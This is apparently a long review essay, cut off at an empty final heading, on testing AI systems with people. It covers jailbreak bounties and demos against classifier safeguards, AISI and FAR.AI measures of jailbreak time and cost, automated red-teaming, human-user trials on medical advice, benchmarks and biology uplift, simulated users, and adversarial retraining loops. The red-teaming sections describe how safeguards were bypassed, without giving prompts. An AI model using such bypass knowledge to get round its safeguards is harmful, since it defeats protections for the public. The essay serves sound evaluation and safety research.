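The filters that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a more usable version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-generated attacks. None of the transformations used to generate those attacks worked on all ten test questions. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company ran a public demo and invited people to break it, as The Decoder (2025) reported. According to an unofficial summary, Learn Anthropic's *Constitutional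 Classifiers*, the system withstood attacks for five days. By the end, four of 339 active participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.

That is good evidence for live testing, because the automated evaluation had not revealed that one approach could defeat the filters on every question. It is less clear why people defeated the demo's filters but not those of the bounty's target. The demo drew more people, and its filters were presumably less strict.

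During the bounty, one report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigators found that the filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through to the user. Testing the filter on stored text would have missed this error, because the filter's decision was correct and the fault existed only in the running system.

Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only a universal jailbreak as success, since one that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues had already argued that making such a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of succeeding at ten independent steps is only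 0.6%. But a patient attacker can retry failed steps, and a partly trained chemist may need help with only two. Willison's objection seems right for these attackers, though the stricter definition suits complete novices.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that outside testers, including the UK institute and its American counterpart, also attacked. It refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. The paper reports that no attack in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. By the calculation above, 1,700 hours without a success rule out only rates above about one success per 570 hours. The successor is far more usable than the first system, but the evidence that it resists attack is weaker.

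### Hours and dollars needed to break a system

When skilled testers eventually break every system, the useful measure is how much effort they need, because a pass-or-fail test would give every system the same result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests since November 2023, describes universal jailbreaks in every system tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time increased from minutes to several hours.

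This comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of misuse, and the time needed varies by expert. Later tests have not simply continued the trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked, so outsiders have a result only for the earlier ones.

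For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate the dollar cost of the cheapest reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the models. The identical conditions make this comparison fairer than most, although FAR.AI did not have equal experience with all four models, since it had also tested versions of Anthropic's filters. The $14,000 estimate is also less than Anthropic had once offered for a single report.

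### Prizes, players and judges

Payment affects what testers do, and it doesn't always make their attacks more successful. Ganguli's crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so some of them reused a template and changed a word or two, which produced many weak attacks. Gray Swan gave contest prizes for the total number of successful attacks, which rewarded people for repeating an attack that worked. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, after participants had practiced for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

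The bounty for Anthropic's filters offered $15,000 per report, but the company paid out $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Some of the crowdworkers received the same rate in 2022. The most capable attackers may well have had better-paid work. Participants could also be paid for getting answers with half the detail of an unguarded one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

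Contest volunteers are keener and more skilled than ordinary users, so their success rates do not measure how often a system fails in normal use. They also do not represent determined criminals, who can spend months on a single question. Any failure the volunteers find is real, but when a company reports that they found none, a more persistent attacker might still find one.

Judges also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports on a tournament between automated attackers and defended models in which the results depended heavily on the judge. An automatic analysis tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks, and human judges for a small fraction. The human judges awarded no points against one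 defender.

Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in Anthropic's bounty mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters, with answers that earned points but would have been much less useful to a weapon maker. They also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% succeeded, because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training reduced the figure to 14%, and the two filters reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training therefore lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, though without the 16% baseline it would appear to have stopped 86% of the attacks.

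Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things or rest on poor measurements. The studies here support this. Attack success rates can rank models within one contest if all the models faced the same people for the same time under the same judge, but they mean very little across contests.

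### Whether programs now replace people

An automated attacker can also adapt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search with a fixed budget of queries. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the automated search found more failures in more categories than manual testing did, and its results were easier to reproduce. This is closer than Li's experiment to the fair comparison, in which both sides get the same number of attempts. But limiting queries doesn't show which method costs less, and one fairly small model without a company's filters around it is an easy target for an automated attacker.

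In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is far more capable than the programs in Li's study, which had almost no success against some defences in 2024. The 2024 gap between people and programs is therefore out of date.

Other evidence suggests that human red-teamers are still needed. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks bypassed defences that had done well on fixed tests, and judged that people are often the most effective attackers. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still relied on human red-teamers from the bug-bounty company HackerOne for its 2026 filters. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), written by Infosys staff and favourable to automation, cites a study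 of 100 generative AI products in which automation widened coverage but human oversight remained essential.

The line between human and automated red-teaming is blurring. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, and people designed the institute's automated technique. Programs now do much of the searching, at a scale no contest could match. People are still needed to notice kinds of failure that the programs weren't set up to find, such as the attack Anthropic's staff found outside their own dataset, and to decide whether a high-scoring answer is actually dangerous.

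If programs do take over, testers will need more interactive access. An automated attacker may have to learn from thousands of responses, which requires a local copy of the model or an API account that the provider won't suspend for sending suspicious requests.

### Which experiments needed a hosted service

Much of this work did not depend on a company's live product. The need for one usually depends on whether the target is a model alone or a model with safeguards around it.

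| Study | Target | Would downloaded weights have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Twelve Anthropic models | In principle, but they were Anthropic's own models |
| Business Wire (DEF CON) | Models from eight developers | Only for models with public weights |
| Li and colleagues | Three open defences, an unlearned model and Cygnet | Yes, except for Cygnet |
| Zou and colleagues | 22 models with simulated tools | For open models such as Llama 3.3 70B |
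| Sharma and colleagues | Claude with input and output filters | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards of leading AI systems | No, where the safeguards are outside the model |
| *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* | GPT-OSS-20B | Yes |

Even where the researchers needed only the weights, Ganguli's crowdworkers needed someone to host the model, since probably few of them owned a machine that could run 52 billion weights. The research team can host the model itself, as with the pacemaker demo. The need for hosting therefore supports the open-source signatories' case for demos more than any claim about commercial products.

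The UK AI Security Institute often had more access than ordinary users. It worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, and says this work revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The work relied on the companies' cooperation, so a member of the public with a paid account could not have repeated it on the same terms.

Hardly any of these experiments took place under real-world conditions in the everyday sense. The agents in Gray Swan's contest had imaginary patients, and participants in the bounty worked through set questions on a system that Anthropic had put up for the purpose. A law could ban all testing on unsuspecting customers and still allow nearly all of these studies, provided that it let researchers host a system for willing testers.

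## Trials with human users: benchmark scores and performance in use

People choose and regulate AI systems partly by their benchmark scores, assuming that a model that answers more questions correctly will be more useful to the person asking. Testing this assumption requires measuring, on the same tasks, how well the model does alone, how well people do without it, and how well people do with it.

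Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) argued in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* that researchers should measure the third directly. In one of the five kinds of task they covered, people answered questions with a model's help. The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. That part used only 30 questions, too few to conclude much about the benchmark, but later trials have been much larger.

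### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

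The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with a model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, or Command R+ from Cohere, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, at most two per person.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used a search engine, did no worse at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

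Users did not always give the models the information they needed. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with users, compared with 94.7% when it had the full scenario. The figures were 67.0% and 99.2% for Llama 3, and 73.2% and 90.8% for Command R+. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left out necessary information in their first message. Only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about further symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

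Users also left out some of the correct conditions that the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions, though the differences between models were small.

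The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A fixed test with one wording of each case would have recorded only one of these answers.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that gave a long list had more chances to match than a person who named one or two. The gap was much smaller on the question about care, which allowed only one answer. Participants answered it correctly 43.0% of the time, about 13 percentage points below the models alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

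A benchmark could still be useful if it predicted which medical problems people would handle badly. To check this, Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in the trial's scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Some scenarios had few matching questions (tinnitus had six), so chance explains part of the weak correlation, but it can't easily explain gaps of 60 points.

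Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone who is really ill has more reason to be careful, can answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out, and may be frightened. Nobody knows whether these differences would make the models more or less helpful. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once models do well with scenarios.

### Benchmark questions as conversations

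In the medical trial, the participants' task differed from the benchmark. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) removed this difference in *ChatBench* by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. They used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and recruited 650 online workers for their main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned a ten-cent bonus for every correct answer. Some could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to try each question on their own before using it.

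Chang and colleagues also tested the models alone, 50 times per question. When the models had to answer with a single letter, A to D, as on many leaderboards, their scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the models answer freely and had GPT-4o pick out the chosen option, the difference fell to 10 points. About half the difference therefore came from an unrealistic answer format, which benchmark makers can correct without recruiting participants.

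The results for conceptual physics, with the models answering freely, show how much the remaining gap matters.

| Share of physics questions answered correctly | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 46% |
| Model alone | 97% | 62% |
| People who went straight to the model | 84% | 67% |
| People who tried the question first | 84% | 73% |

GPT-4o scored 13 points higher on its own than people did when using it. The standard errors of the two scores are about 2 and 3 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points. The gap is more than three times that, which is too large to attribute to chance. People gained 29 points from using the model. They would have gained 42 if they had always obtained and accepted the answer it gives when tested alone, so they got about 70% of that gain.

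GPT-4o's benchmark score in physics was 35 points higher than Llama's. When people used the models to answer questions, the lead shrank to 17 points, or 11 among those who tried the question first. Even that lead was partly luck, because the people assigned to GPT-4o also did better without help. Using a model raised people's scores by 29 points with GPT-4o and by 21 to 27 points with Llama. The 35-point difference would mislead someone choosing between an expensive model and a small one that runs on a phone. Across all the subjects, GPT-4o's lead shrank from 25 points to 9, or to 5 among people who tried the question first.

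The scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance. Even a formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

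Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user asks the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. The researchers also looked at over 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when tested alone. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in just 36% of them. Often the user had asked a related but different question, such as a mathematics problem with necessary information left out, which resembles the missing symptoms in the medical trial.

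The study's design contributed to this by preventing participants from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues argue that people with their own question usually haven't written it down, so they have nothing to paste. That seems right for a patient with stomach pain but less so for a student with a worksheet. For the student, the model's score alone may be a better guide to performance in use.

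Conversation also corrected some of the models' errors. Users working with a model sometimes correctly answered questions that the model nearly always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the user the correct answer, so a different wording must have helped. People who answered a question before talking to the model corrected 54% of their wrong answers afterward and abandoned only 10% of their right ones.

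The ChatBench participants benefited from the models, whereas the medical participants did not. One likely reason is that ChatBench participants working alone had no other help, while the medical control group could consult the NHS website. ChatBench participants could also see four possible answers, one of which was correct, which makes good advice easier to recognise. How much a model helps depends on what people would otherwise have used, so testing the model alone cannot measure it.

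### Laboratory work and programming

Governments and AI companies watch biology benchmarks closely, because a model that teaches a novice laboratory skills might also help someone make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's high scores lead to practical skill in novices. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

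All participants had a four-hour introduction to using language models before the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked their questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

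The researchers had preregistered completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as their primary outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The models may still have helped, but too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to detect a benefit reliably. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

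Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Their analysis of all five tasks together estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a lower chance of success and a large benefit, though it makes a threefold increase unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the primary result.

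Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource. Videos show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample sterile, which written instructions convey poorly. On the DNA task, the models frequently recommended wrong sequences and reagents, mistakes a novice may not notice. People who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

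Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit when novices did tasks on a computer. They gave 57 people questions and programming tasks from eight biology-related test sets, some with models from the same generation and some with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

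On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices using AI models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts with internet access scored 22.2%. Yet models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while people using models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes trusted the models too little, since about half of model users expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

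The one exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early, so the result is weak evidence that people and models do better together.

The laboratory trial and the screen-based study used overlapping models, and their results are compatible. Models that do well on written questions help novices answer written questions, though less than they could. Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to whether a novice can keep cells alive. A government that estimates the danger from the screen-based results alone could overestimate how much current users gain, but the laboratory trial is too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success.

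Experienced users can also gain less than benchmarks suggest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so asking users whether a tool helps is not a substitute for timing them.

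In February 2026, METR reported that data from a second trial, with newer tools, pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the estimates unreliable. Many developers did not submit tasks that they were no longer willing to do without AI. If these were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would underestimate the benefit. Trials of this kind become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

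### Simulated users

A researcher who can't afford a trial can have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with GPT-4o as the patient. In 300 conversations, they told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in plain language and ask another model for help.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their results also varied much less. The researchers ran ten conversations for each model and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario was only weakly related to the real participants' performance at choosing care, and was not related to their performance at naming conditions. A developer relying on the simulation would have overestimated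 how well real users would do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

Chang and colleagues found that a simulator can improve if it learns from real users. Without such training, the conversations of their simulated users, also played by GPT-4o, predicted people's accuracy worse than the plain benchmark did. The correlations with the results of real users were:

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8B |
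|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. The team then trained it on participants' conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. This made its predictions more accurate, although for Llama they were only slightly better than those of the plain benchmark. The test used new questions but the same subject areas, the same two models and the same pool of online workers. It is still unclear how well the simulator would predict results for patients or for people using newer models. A trained simulator may extend the findings of a trial with human users, but it needs data from such a trial for its training.

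Some newer benchmarks include interaction in the test. In one task from Yue and colleagues, a model must reproduce a web page from an incomplete description. In each of 20 rounds, it submits a draft and asks one yes-or-no question, which a second model answers by comparing the draft with the target page. All six models scored higher than they did with a single round, by 0.15 to 3.9 points on scores of roughly 50. The task tests whether a model asks useful questions, but few real clients would compare 20 drafts with a finished picture of what they want, and many don't have such a picture.

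*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person carrying out everyday physical tasks, such as putting away chemicals or cooking for guests with allergies. The assistant under test sees the scene from the person's viewpoint and gives advice in words. A second model plays the person and turns the advice into actions such as grabbing a cup. The software then checks whether everything ended up in the right place. The best of 12 models, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 41.7% of the 120 tasks.

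Wang and colleagues instruct the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance instead of acting on its own intentions. The simulated person completes every task with a perfect assistant and none without help, so any failure with a particular assistant points to its guidance. This makes the simulation useful for comparing assistants. But real people in the medical trial often failed to act on correct suggestions, and people without a model did at least as well as those with one. Someone in her own kitchen may ignore good advice, but she may also notice unprompted that the fridge is open. The benchmark could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an assistant would work for her.

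The largest of these simulations is by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They generated 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults to test whether the models' behaviour supports or undermines users' wellbeing. Another model judged the conversations. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the relevant tests and showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7%. A majority of the human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

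Experts also assessed how realistic the simulated users were, which is a weaker check than comparing simulated results with those of real people on the same tasks, as the medical and MMLU studies did. Bean's simulated patients described their symptoms in ordinary language and still led to the wrong conclusions. ImpactBench also scores what a model does in a conversation, such as whether it encourages a student to reason independently. Finding out whether the student learns more as a result would require a trial.

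Simulations are better at finding a model's weaknesses than at predicting what users will achieve. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse, on average, when they received the same instructions over several turns instead of all at once. Developers can use a script that splits up instructions to find and work on this problem without recruiting anybody, but they can't use it to find out which symptoms a worried parent will forget to mention.

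### Old models in purpose-built interfaces

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. A preprint followed in 2025, and the journal version appeared in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant finished. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 during that trial, so participants had access to it for only about the last two weeks. None of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 appeared in any of these human trials.

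The exact percentages are therefore out of date, and Bean and colleagues do not claim to know whether newer models would do better with real users. A newer model might ask more questions before giving advice, which would recover some of the missing symptoms. Or it might score higher on exams while its users still leave out the same information, which would widen the gap between exam scores and performance with users. The reasons for the failures will probably stay relevant longer than the scores, since people will still not know which symptoms matter. But only a new trial could show how well a current model performs with such users.

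Trials also tend to test something other than the product people use. Participants in the medical trial used a chat page built for the study, which sent their messages to the models through APIs. Chang and colleagues also built a chat page, and the models in the laboratory trial lacked their usual safety filters. The extra components in a company's own app could change the advice. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns in its title against assuming that results from an API also apply to a chatbot app.

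With a purpose-built page, a research team can hide which model a participant is using, keep the settings the same for everyone and save every conversation. An ordinary account with a chat product does not guarantee any of this. The team still depends on the provider of any model it cannot host itself. The medical researchers had to replace 98 participants because models reached through APIs failed to respond in time, and although they could have hosted Llama 3 themselves, they could not have hosted GPT-4o.

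## Training on data from live interaction

The open-source signatories claimed that testing a running system exposes its faults and also makes it more robust. A developer can check the second claim by retraining a model on the failures people find and measuring whether the new version fails less often on inputs it was not trained on.

### How the loop works

Testers send inputs to a running model and read its answers. When an answer looks wrong, other people check whether the model or the tester made the mistake. If the model did, the developer stores the input with the correct answer. The developer later retrains the model on the stored examples and puts the new version online, and the testers start again.

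People who write examples for a static dataset usually don't see how any model handles them, so many of the examples may teach the model nothing new. Testers who interact with the current model can concentrate on what it gets wrong, and once retraining has fixed a weakness, they have to look for another. But their examples depend on which model they were attacking, and a collection of one model's failures may be a poor sample of what users ask.

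An outsider who finds a hundred failures in a closed product can only report them, because the developer alone can retrain the model.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the loop for three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Online workers received a passage and one of these labels, then wrote a statement that fitted the label but that they hoped the model would misjudge. After each attempt they saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. A model mistake counted as verified only if at least two people confirmed the label.

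Verified mistakes made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round added harder material such as news and fiction, and the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. But the researchers had also replaced the first round's model, BERT, with a stronger one, RoBERTa, so the improvement can't be attributed to retraining alone.

Before training on any of the workers' examples, BERT scored 28.8% on the third round's test. Training on the first two rounds raised its score to 33.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Adding the third round's own examples raised it to 46.1%. Training on the earlier rounds had done little to prepare the model for new attacks on new kinds of text. Its score on an ordinary test of the same task stayed at about 91% throughout.

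*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform with four tasks. In one task, trained analysts wrote posts over four rounds to mislead a hate-speech detector, which the team retrained after each round. For about half of the later posts, the analysts also wrote a minimally altered version that reversed the correct label. The final detector scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models presented with HateCheck.

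That is evidence of improvement outside the loop. But no comparison group of analysts wrote as many posts without a model to attack, so the analysts' training or the paired posts might explain the gain. Kiela and colleagues also warn that testers may focus on one weakness until the model forgets what it learned earlier, so they recommend testing each new version on every previous round.

### One round or twenty

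Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, added the missing comparison group. They randomly assigned online workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages in one of three ways: trying to fool the model BERT, trying to fool the model ELECTRA, or working without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that succeeded, so they could double their pay.

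The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all using the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. The table shows the share of test questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

| Training questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | Questions on news articles | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
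| Random sample of those written to fool BERT | 21.3% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved results on other people's attempts to fool models but worsened them on most other material. When the researchers trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than these attacks on nine of 12 outside datasets. Keeping only the successful attacks worsened results further, so developers who store only a model's failures risk the same outcome. Mixing in 23,100 ordinary questions reduced the disadvantage of a random sample of attacks to 2.6 points on news and 1.3 on trivia.

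Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds of the passage-and-statement task using ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers and five other experts then wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same passages, without a model to attack.

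The model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate for the first four rounds. By the end, the model from the full loop made 26% fewer errors than that model and was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. Statements from the loop cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because the benefit of adding more ordinary statements soon levelled off.

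They also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each group's statements. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with attacks on the unchanged model and 85.8% with attacks on the retrained one. For ALBERT, repeated retraining accounted for a little under half of a fairly small gain, and the rest came from having workers attack a model at all.

The two studies' apparently conflicting results are compatible, because Kaushik's single round corresponds to the early part of Wallace's experiment, when training on ordinary data also gave better results. Kaushik's workers faced models that never changed, so they could keep exploiting the same weakness. They wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning and fewer about dates and people, which the models probably handled well. Wallace's workers had to vary their attacks as the model improved, and their sentences became more complex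 over the rounds.

The tests also differed. Kaushik's covered new subjects, whereas the 26% improvement was on new statements about the same ten passages that workers had already attacked extensively, with about 700 training examples for each passage. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, the models from all three groups performed about as well as one another and the starting model. So neither study found that attacking a model makes it generally more robust. Wallace's does show that many rounds can make a model more reliable on the material people probe, which would be more useful to a company whose chatbot answers questions about a few products than to the maker of a general assistant.

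The four studies used small models and questions with one correct answer, so their exact figures are of little use for judging current chatbots. Facebook's AI researchers (now part of Meta) took part in all four, including the one with the most discouraging result for their own method.

### A chatbot open to the public

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot online for adults in the United States to see whether it could learn from them. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than let it change during conversations.

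The team expected some users to be malicious. In a simulation, they trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from examples that users had labelled. When all the users were helpful, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half were "trolls" who gave false labels, it rose to 31%. Trolls who only mislabelled unsafe messages as safe still caused a 21% error rate. The best countermeasure, which judged each user's whole record as well as each label, reduced the 31% rate to 12%. Even a perfect filter would have left it at 8%, because removing the trolls also removes half the data. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) covers these experiments in detail.

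Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of participants from the public held hostile or toxic conversations, as judged by an automatic filter. Carelessness or honest disagreement was also a problem, since paid raters considered 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical to be good.

The team trained a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, and 88.8% of the time when trained on only 22,928 labels from paid raters. Combining the raters' labels with filtered user feedback raised this to just 89.2%. The team measured accuracy against raters' judgements, which favoured the raters' labels, but user feedback clearly added little once the team had those labels.

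The conversations themselves were more valuable. On a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on users' thumbs raised the share of good replies, as scored by the classifier, from 83.3% to 85.1%. Training on the classifier's labels for all the chatbot's past replies raised it to 90.4%. Other public dialogue datasets brought no gain. These scores may be too high because the classifier had helped to train the model it was scoring, but the share of the full-sized chatbot's replies judged good also rose, from 85.3% to 94.4%.

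This is a real improvement from a public demo, but it doesn't show that public users were necessary, because Meta did not pay people to hold a similar number of conversations for comparison. The better version also depended on the paid labels and a new training method.

Meta also retrained the separate filter that blocked unsafe messages. Its score on conversations from the demo rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, on a measure that combines missed unsafe messages and false alarms. The old filter had been running during the demo, so any unsafe replies that reached users were ones it had already missed, which made its starting score look especially poor. The score barely changed on three older test sets and fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, which crowdworkers had written to fool such filters.

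### Before-and-after results from 2026

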